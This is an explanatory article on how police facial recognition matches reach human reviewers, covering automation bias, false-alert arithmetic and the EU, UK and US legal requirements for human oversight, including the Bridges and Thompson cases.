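# Human oversight of facial recognition and AI surveillance: what the rules require, and when review becomes a rubber stamp

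## How a face match reaches a human reviewer

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to identify people in recordings, to find wanted people in crowds, and to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are. In 2024 live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales, and police ran 252,798 searches on faces from earlier footage, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology.

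Facial recognition software sometimes reports a false match, meaning a match between images of two different people. Laws and police policies therefore often allow its use only if a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. That check is one form of human oversight, which covers all the ways people can understand, check, overrule or stop an AI system in use. The person who makes the check, called the reviewer here, might be an operator in a police van, a constable on the pavement or a detective at a desk. The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what the system shows them, which depends on how the matching works.

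### From a face to a score

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for police in England and Wales, divides the process into six stages. Staff first assemble reference images, and the software converts each face into a biometric template, which is a set of numerical values. A camera then films people as they pass. The software detects each face in the footage, makes a template from it and compares that template with the stored ones. In the last stage, matching, each comparison produces a similarity score.

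A higher score means a closer likeness, but the score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Scores from different products are not comparable, because each algorithm makes its own kind of template. A police force that changes its algorithm has to generate new templates from the original photographs (College of Policing, *Terminology*, 2022).

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Raising it removes false matches but also some true ones, and a small change can have a large effect. *Annex 16*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) face recognition tests, lists several thresholds calibrated on white men for one developer's algorithm. At a threshold of 2.987, 30% of searches for men who were not in the database produced a match, compared with 0.03% at 3.358.

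The risk of a false match also grows with the number of images searched. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single picture, usually to confirm a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. A one-to-many search compares it with every image in a collection, and each extra image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. Police searches for unknown or wanted people are one-to-many, so their error rates are hard to interpret without the number of images. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives a false alert risk of no more than 1 in 6,000 in testing, with 10,000 images on the list. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live operations by London's Metropolitan Police, shows lists of about 18,000 images that summer. The factsheet says the rate in practice has been far better than in the test.

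NIST (2019) calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". An investigative search returns a ranked candidate list of the most similar faces, even if the person is not in the database, so somebody has to work out whether any of them is the right one. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the correct face often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, which made human judgement necessary.

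An older NIST test measured face searches with and without a human examiner. With 1.6 million people in the database and the most accurate algorithm of the time, an examiner willing to look through 50 candidates needed to look at only 3 on average before finding the right one. "Lights-out" identification uses a high threshold instead of an examiner. With the threshold set to let through one false candidate for every two searches, the system found the right person 89% of the time.

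### A live alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of wanted or listed people. The first human decisions come well before any alert, when an authorising officer approves the place, time and watchlist criteria, and staff select the images. For immigration operations at UK ports, the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) require a match threshold above 0.64 and forbid staff from loading the watchlist more than 24 hours in advance.

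The software processes nearly everyone without human involvement. If a face does not match anyone on the list, the system deletes its template automatically. A reviewer becomes involved only when a score above the threshold produces an alert. In this step, which the College of Policing calls adjudication, an officer on the ground assesses the alert, with help from the system's operator if necessary, and decides whether to approach the person. The officer has to allow for things that may have made the match less reliable, such as dim light, glare, a head covering or a downturned face.

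At the ports, the process has more steps. A police officer at the equipment reviews the image and, if it seems to match, refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If the immigration officer agrees, a colleague receives a description of the passenger, approaches them, establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status, and decides what to do. The second reviewer therefore sees only alerts that the police officer has already accepted.

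The Home Office states that an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, and that the officer who makes the approach is responsible for the decision even if the operator favours an approach. Officers should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds for arrest or detention. However, if the person does not cooperate, an officer who honestly believes that an immediate arrest is necessary may make it and complete the checks as soon as practicable afterwards, which means the most thorough check takes place after the arrest.

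### A retrospective search

Retrospective facial recognition starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that might come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a witness's phone. The database searched is usually much larger than a watchlist. Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST.

*Retrospective Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police's policy on such searches, divides the process into nine stages, several of which involve people. Someone completes a submission form, which must record that less intrusive methods have failed or would not work. If the picture contains several faces, the user selects the ones to search. The software then makes the template, runs the comparison and returns a ranked list of potential matches with their scores.

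The user must then decide whether any of the matches is "viable". The policy requires users to make an independent judgement and forbids them to assume that a high rank makes a match correct. For a viable match, they write a report that names the features they think are similar, such as the ear, the hairline or a scar, and confirms that they have considered image quality, lighting and the time between the two photographs. If factors like these make them doubt a match, they should consider asking a specialist team for a second opinion before rejecting it. The policy has no equivalent step before a user accepts a match.

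The report then goes to the investigating officer as intelligence, with a warning that it is not an expert facial comparison and does not meet the evidential standard for recognition. The investigator can look for evidence, independent of the face match, that supports or refutes it, and the policy mentions intelligence checks and local enquiries among the options. A constable may also consider whether the match, like a description that fits a suspect, gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. At least two human decisions therefore come between the candidate list and an arrest, but the investigator usually starts with a name that a colleague has already picked.

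### A scan on an officer's phone

South Wales Police and Gwent Police also use a phone app, and the Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users. When officers are unsure who they are dealing with, they photograph the person and submit the image for an immediate search. The College of Policing treats this as fundamentally different from live recognition because an officer chooses which image to submit.

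The human decision to look into someone therefore comes before the search. The officer can compare the result with the person's face at close range and ask questions, and so is better placed to check the match than a colleague studying a blurred still. But one officer can also take the picture, read the result and act on it without anyone else being involved. An empty result shows only that no image in that database scored high enough, so the person may still be wanted.

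Other surveillance tools send alerts to people in much the same way. Number-plate readers compare the plates of passing vehicles with a list, and gun detectors search camera footage for shapes that resemble a firearm. With both, a person may have to decide within seconds whether the alert is right.

### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs without such approval, and can intervene. One operation can include both. The officer who reviews a live alert is in the loop, because nobody should approach the passer-by until that officer has decided. The commander who oversees the deployment and can suspend it is on the loop. Nobody is in the loop for the thousands of faces that score below the threshold.

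The College of Policing counts both the technology and the decisions of the human in the loop towards a live system's accuracy. This makes sense if reviewers reject false matches and keep true ones. It works less well if they have automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, despite other available information that should make them doubt it.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People may act on a wrong output. For example, an officer might stop a man after an alert even though he is plainly twenty years younger than the person on the watchlist. People may also miss someone the system did not flag. An officer who half-recognises a wanted woman from a briefing might let her walk by because there was no alert, and a detective might drop a good suspect whose face was not on the candidate list.

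The words "other available information" matter in this definition. If two strangers look so alike that a careful person with plenty of time would confuse them, a reviewer's mistake in approving the match is not evidence of automation bias.

### How many errors there are to find

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 9. If it also produces one false alert for every 10,000 other faces, the reviewer will see about 14 alerts, of which about 5 are false. A more accurate system that also finds 9 but produces one false alert for every 50,000 other faces would give the reviewer about 10 alerts, of which about 1 is false.

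The false share of all alerts is *Nf* / (*Nf* + *Wd*), where *W* is the number of people on the watchlist who pass the camera, *d* is the share of them the system detects, *N* is the number of other people who pass, and *f* is the share of those others who cause false alerts. Because *N* is so much larger than *W*, even a tiny *f* can mean that most of the alerts a reviewer sees are false. In the table, the crowd and the 9 correct alerts stay the same, and only the false alert rate changes.

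| False alert rate | False alerts | All alerts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit in the Home Office procedures) | 50 | 59 | 85% |
| 1 in 6,000 (the worst test result in *Police use of facial recognition*) | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

A reviewer who approved every alert without looking would be right 9 times out of 14 at a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000, and 9 times out of 10 at a rate of 1 in 50,000. The more accurate system does less harm to passers-by, but its reviewer sees fewer errors and gets less practice at finding them. Someone who worked one such shift a week would see about 260 false alerts a year with the weaker system and about 52 with the better one, and the rarity of false alerts may itself affect the reviewer's attention. Reviewers of alerts can't catch the tenth person on the watchlist, who walked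 past without triggering one.

Whether an alert is correct depends as much on who is in the crowd as on the software. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The false alert rate per face scanned was far lower than any in the table, but 100% of alerts were wrong because the system correctly identified nobody on the list.

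A deployment at Oxford Circus on 23 July 2026 had the opposite result. The Metropolitan Police estimated that the cameras captured 50,465 faces, almost exactly the crowd size in the example, and recorded 12 alerts, none of them false. Officers confirmed 11 of the matches. They classed the twelfth as true but unconfirmed, which under the College of Policing definitions means that someone judged the two images to show the same person, but no encounter with that person confirmed or disproved it. The number of errors in such a log therefore depends partly on the reviewers' own judgement.

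## What European Union law requires of the reviewer

Two sets of European Union (EU) rules govern the human check on a face match. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for organisations that make or use AI systems, including duties towards the people who oversee those systems. Older data protection laws restrict fully automated decisions. Because the tests differ, a police force could meet one set of rules without meeting the other.

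The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those for remote biometric identification. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The definition covers live and retrospective facial recognition but not a one-to-one check at a passport gate. A scan on an officer's phone is harder to classify, because the person is standing in front of the officer and may have agreed to the photograph.

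A police force can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the Act's main provision on oversight, has five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems, including their interfaces, must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. A company that sells face search software should therefore allow for a busy officer who treats the top-ranked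 candidate as an identification.

Paragraph 3 divides the work between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider might add a prompt for the reviewer to check image quality, or tell police to send blurred pictures to a specialist. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

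Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must make possible for the people who oversee the system.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing a sudden rise in false alerts |
| (b) | Remain aware of possible automation bias | Learning in training that a high-ranked candidate can be the wrong person |
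| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a similarity score is not a probability |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejecting every face on a candidate list |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Suspending a live deployment when a camera fails |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Clause (d) protects the reviewer's freedom to disagree in any particular situation, and a police force that disciplined officers for declining to act on alerts would undermine that freedom. But the clause does not require anyone to use it, so a reviewer could go years without overriding the system.

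### Two people must confirm an identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "action" seems broad enough to include approaching a passer-by as well as arresting one. If one of the two reviewers rejects the match, the condition is not met, but the paragraph does not stop the deployer from asking a third person.

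*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. Under the recital, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

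Two officers in the same van might therefore comply by each pressing a button. "Separately" naturally means that each person reaches a judgement without relying on the other's, but the Act does not define the word, and the second officer may already know what the first decided. The procedure at British ports, where an immigration officer re-examines alerts that a police officer has accepted, would probably satisfy the rule if EU law applied there.

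The paragraph then makes an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person rule does not apply to them where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. That judgement has to be made in law, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot simply invoke the exception. The paragraph gives no test for what counts as disproportionate and does not require lawmakers to replace the second reviewer with another safeguard. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

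The recital's only justification for the exception is the "specificities" of these fields. Speed is an obvious argument for it, since a wanted man may be out of sight before a second trained officer has looked at the alert. A small border post may also have only one trained officer on duty at night. The argument from speed is much weaker for retrospective searches, where a few minutes' delay seldom matters, yet the exception covers them too. The two-person rule is therefore strongest for private companies and for public bodies outside these fields, and lawmakers can remove it where a false match may lead to arrest, detention or deportation.

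### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" has no definition, but it could reasonably include enough time, a decent screen and a superior who accepts the reviewer's decision to reject a match. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

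Paragraph 10 sets special rules for retrospective searches, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, police need permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. But police do not need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover a detective trying to identify a burglar from a CCTV still, which is one of the most familiar uses of the technology.

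The same paragraph forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a threat of crime or a missing person. It also bars police from taking a decision "based solely on the output" of the system if that decision has an adverse legal effect on someone. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's list of forbidden uses, contains the equivalent ban for live identification.

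The meaning of "solely" here is open to argument. Suppose a detective arrests a woman because a search returned her name and a colleague agreed that the faces looked alike. On a lenient reading, the colleague's judgement was a further basis for the arrest, so the police have complied. On a stricter reading, the colleague only rechecked the output using the same two pictures, and the police would also need evidence independent of the match, such as phone records that place her near the scene.

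The wording somewhat favours the stricter reading, because it refers to the output on which the decision rests and does not mention who made the decision. The ban would also add little to Article 14 if a brief human check were enough. But neither provision settles the matter, and lawmakers may have meant the ban as a minimum for places where national law removes the two-person rule.

### When the duties begin

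Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

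The Act applies to systems that were on the market before December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The December 2027 cutoff applies to the first unit of a type and model to go on sale or into service, so a police force could install an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A private company with the same model would have no duties under Article 14 or 26 until the design changed significantly.

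| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on adverse decisions based solely on live identification | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for new systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Articles 14 and 26, for other older systems | When the design changes significantly |

The ban on adverse decisions based solely on a retrospective search is part of Article 26, so it takes effect on the later dates. For now, the Act prohibits police from detaining someone solely because of a live alert, but no equivalent rule is in effect for a match from stored video.

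The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent, trained overseers, so the change may matter more for colleagues outside that role, such as an investigator who receives a match from a specialist unit.

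### Decisions that are "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand that a human intervene.

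When police process data to investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, require suitable measures to protect the person's rights.

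Adding human reviewers does not change a system's high-risk status under the AI Act, but one human decision-maker may be enough to take a decision outside the prohibition in Article 22 or Article 11. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer even if that person never changes anything, and courts have to assess how much the reviewer contributed.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with part of this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The bank made the final decision, but the referring German court reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, and the bank might have been unable to explain a score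 it had not calculated.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the case broadly and argue that the test is whether the automated step was decisive for the outcome, even if the person who took the final decision had real power to choose differently. They conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. This fits the Court's reasoning, but the ruling was about the agency that produced the score, and the judges did not have to decide whether the bank's refusal was also solely automated.

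Police use of a face match resembles *SCHUFA* when one unit sends a name to an investigator who almost always acts on it. But the credit score involved no human judgement, whereas someone in the unit has usually picked the candidate from a list. A court would first have to consider how much that choice contributed. The Court was also interpreting the GDPR. The Directive uses similar words, but the Court did not extend its ruling to the police.

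### Human review of passenger data

An earlier ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), dealt more directly with police surveillance. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the law on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines send to government units. Software compares these records with databases and preset risk criteria. The EU directive behind the law already required staff to review each match individually, without automation, before passing it on.

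The judges noted that individual review found at least five out of six people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 to be false hits. The reviewers were clearly not approving everything, but the figure does not show how many false hits they let through, because it counts only the errors they recognised.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the units must set objective criteria for checking whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must also check that the process does not discriminate, and each unit must keep records that let others verify that it acted lawfully. If the human review contradicts the software, the authorities should, where appropriate, prefer the human result.

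The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. Staff might be unable to find out why such a system flagged a passenger, which could make individual review pointless. A person reviewing a facial recognition match may not know why the algorithm gave it a high score either, but can at least compare the two pictures.

The ruling covers passenger data, so it does not directly govern face searches. But it requires criteria for the review itself, which Article 14 does not provide. Article 14 describes what reviewers must understand and be able to do, but not what should lead them to accept or reject a match.

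### Awareness of bias or prevention of it

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is to clause (b) of Article 14(4), which to their knowledge is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it. A reviewer who learned about the bias in training could still accept a wrong match at the end of a ten-hour shift. Other measures, such as a lighter workload, might reduce the bias without raising awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which they could satisfy with a warning in the manual.

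Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act gives this duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Clause (b) applies to the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But psychologists have also linked automation bias to fatigue, training, workload and accountability, much of which is up to the deployer. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention the bias. They suggest reading it together with Article 14, so that "competence, training and support" includes measures against automation bias.

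The best reply begins with Article 14(1), which requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*. If a warning does not change how reviewers behave, oversight is not effective and the provider has not complied. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this interpretation, which makes awareness one of several requirements, alongside the power to override and, where required, a second reviewer.

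There is also a case for modest wording. Researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in many settings and how to reduce it, so a law that prescribed one remedy might prescribe the wrong one. Strong measures can also lead reviewers to overcorrect and reject good matches, and police may then let a dangerous suspect go. The two scholars acknowledge both problems and propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

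This reply is convincing as an interpretation of the Act, but it leaves standards and future court rulings to determine what providers must do in practice. Delays to the standards were one reason for the Omnibus, and their development is still contentious. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Until there are more detailed standards or rulings, a provider who adds little more than a warning can at least argue that it has enabled awareness.

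### The Supervisor's paper on oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, takes a practical approach to oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation. It defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. These definitions set a higher standard than the AI Act's list of abilities, because a reviewer who has every power in Article 14 but does not improve decisions does not provide meaningful oversight.

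Much of the paper is about mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. Many systems have no mechanism for this, even if they can detect that they are uncertain. For example, a face search with no threshold always returns a candidate list. The EDPS recommends confidence scores to help operators judge an output's reliability, but a similarity score cannot do this unless someone also explains how often matches with that score are wrong.

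Automation affects human judgement, and assuming otherwise is another mistake. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

The paper also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement could also mean that the officers had weighed the same facts and reached the same answer. We would need to know what they did when the tool was wrong to tell which explanation is right.

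The EDPS adds that people with the authority to override a system may still hesitate, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. It therefore proposes "a presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on recommendations. The deployer should treat the system as if it ran autonomously and set up effective oversight on that basis. For live facial recognition, this would mean planning as though officers caught no false alerts and every one led to a stop.

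### What a deployer would have to show

Some of the evidence for compliance is ordinary paperwork. Training records and job descriptions can show that reviewers are competent and have authority to reject a match, and staff rotas can show whether they had time to look. To show that it followed the two-person rule, the deployer would need logs of both verifications, or it would have to cite the law that removes the requirement. Article 26 requires police to document each retrospective search in the case file and to submit annual reports on their use of such systems, although they may leave out sensitive operational data. If the stricter reading of "solely" is right, the file for an arrest should also contain evidence other than the match.

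Public authorities will also have to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them, and the assessment must describe their oversight arrangements. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a standard questionnaire for these assessments. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidance that the Commission planned for 2026, including on the obligations of providers and deployers.

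Proving that the oversight works is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. Awareness is a state of mind, and according to Laux and Ruschemeier, investigators can rarely tell from a single decision whether automation bias influenced it. They would need many decisions, or an expensive experiment that recreated the working conditions. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Two approvals three seconds apart, for instance, would be hard to defend as careful comparisons.

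It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails an 80% fairness threshold, but people may still disagree about whether the result is unfair. The right decision is clearer in facial recognition, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't, and later enquiries often establish which. A police force that recorded those results could count how many false matches its reviewers caught and how many they approved.

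Data protection law also raises a problem of proof because, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, it is almost impossible for an outsider to establish that a human really made a decision. A deployer with only a log of approvals would struggle to show that one did, whereas written reasons from before the arrest would give a court something to examine. A police force that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could also have deleted them by the time a wrongful arrest reaches court.

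## What British and American rules require of the reviewer

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general statute like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes the legal basis in England and Wales as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. Police policy therefore sets much of what a British reviewer must do. In the United States, the reviewer's duties depend on the state, sometimes on the city, and in Detroit on a lawsuit settlement.

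### The human failsafe in *Bridges*

The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. One of his arguments was based on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. South Wales Police had not established whether its software made more errors with some groups than others. The force pointed out that officers reviewed each possible match before anyone intervened.

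The judges did not think this answered the complaint. The equality duty concerns the process a public body follows, so checking individual matches could not replace an inquiry into the software. The judges added that people also misidentify faces, and that the risk may be especially high when the person is of a different race. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the force still had to satisfy itself that the software was not unacceptably biased.

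An example supports the court's reasoning. Suppose a system produces 20 false alerts for Black passers-by and 10 for an equally large group of white passers-by. If officers reject 80% of the false alerts in each group, they will wrongly stop four Black people and two white people. The review prevents 24 wrongful stops, but a Black passer-by is still twice as likely to face one. Reviewers would remove the difference only if they were better at spotting errors with Black faces than with white faces, and the court had reason to fear they would be worse.

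*Bridges* therefore treats human review as an addition to testing the software. It sets no standard for the review, such as how long an officer should look or how sure they should be.

The court also found that the force's policies left too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. It did approve of the immediate deletion of data on people who did not match, with no opportunity for a human to see it. Keeping the data from human view protects those people, though an officer's attention is supposed to benefit anyone who triggers an alert.

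### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second major case, against London's Metropolitan Police. In February 2024 the force's cameras had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on a watchlist. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to Big Brother Watch, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he had shown several identity documents.

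Brothers can look alike, so the false match is not surprising. It is more troubling that the officers doubted the match but continued the encounter and left Thompson to disprove it. A rule that an officer must review each alert does little for a passer-by if an officer who suspects an error can continue anyway.

The High Court never ruled on whether the stop was lawful. The police replaced their policy in September 2024, and Thompson and Carlo withdrew the original claim on terms that included a payment to Thompson. They then challenged the new policy, and the court dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026.

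The two judges had to decide whether the policy was clear enough to count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights. A power fails this test if its scope depends in practice on the will of the people who use it. Thompson and Carlo argued that officers could send the cameras to almost any busy part of London.

The policy permits live facial recognition (LFR) only in crime or missing person hotspots, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across, in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for growth in crime. Each deployment must also meet rules on the watchlist, the location and proportionality. LBC quoted the judges' conclusion that the policy gave "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used".

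The police clearly won on the rules for deployment, but the court said little about the reviewer. The parties did not dispute how officers handle alerts, and the claimants did not argue that the stops were disproportionate. Neither ground relied on the equality duty, so *Bridges* remains the leading authority on the human failsafe. The narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, as Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch supported Thompson's bid to appeal.

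### Who decides after an alert in London

Like the national guidance, the current policy leaves an officer on the ground to decide what to do after an alert, with support from an operator who watches the video. The judgment describes the officers on the ground, called "engagement officers", as specially trained.

The system blurs the face of everyone who has not triggered an alert, so neither the officer nor the operator can use the video to find a person the software has missed. The blurring protects privacy, but it limits the operator to correcting false alerts.

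The policy's retention rules limit what anyone can check later. With some exceptions, police delete the video within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours. Thompson issued his claim three months after the stop. Under the current rules, police would ordinarily have deleted both by then, and a court might have to rely on officers' notes and memories to judge how carefully they had compared the faces.

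### "Meaningful human involvement" in the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer to a legal test of what a reviewer must contribute. It amended the data protection rules for police and for other organisations so that a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU's data protection laws restrict "solely" automated decisions without defining how much a person must contribute. The British wording makes it harder to argue that a decision is not solely automated when the officer reviewing it clicks "approve" on everything.

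The Act does not define "meaningful". The only factor it requires an organisation to consider is how far the decision relies on profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. That helps with a tool that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend, but is less useful for a face match, which estimates whether two pictures show the same person and may not be profiling. The Act does not list other obvious candidates, such as the reviewer's training, time and authority.

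The test affects police because face templates used to identify people are sensitive data. If a decision relies on such data and has a significant adverse effect on someone, police can take it without meaningful human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. A force that treated an alert as an order to arrest would therefore need a legal basis for automated arrest. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. They could rule out a three-second approval, or declare that a brief check is enough.

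An officer who accepts an alert after a careful comparison leaves the same log entry as one who approves it without looking. The Act's test depends on what the officer did, so a log of approvals alone would be little proof in Britain, as in the EU. British courts may consider *SCHUFA*, the EU ruling on credit scores, but do not have to follow it.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government responded to its consultation with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The government intends to legislate, so none of the measures is in force. The framework would give authorised users specific powers and obligations, and create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), it would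 apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the accompanying announcement, describes four main changes for police:

- A new watchdog would advise on standards and scrutinise police use. In extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction against a force.
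- Police technologies would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- Police could use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and led by intelligence, which the government explains as a belief that wanted people could be present in the area.
- The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

The duty to test for bias would put part of *Bridges* into statute. None of the four changes directly concerns how an officer should review an alert. The announcement comes closest in a comment by Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supports live recognition "with a real police officer making the final decision". Officers already make that decision, and they did when they stopped Thompson. The code of practice seems the natural place for more detailed duties, such as a minimum standard for accepting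 a match or a requirement to record reasons.

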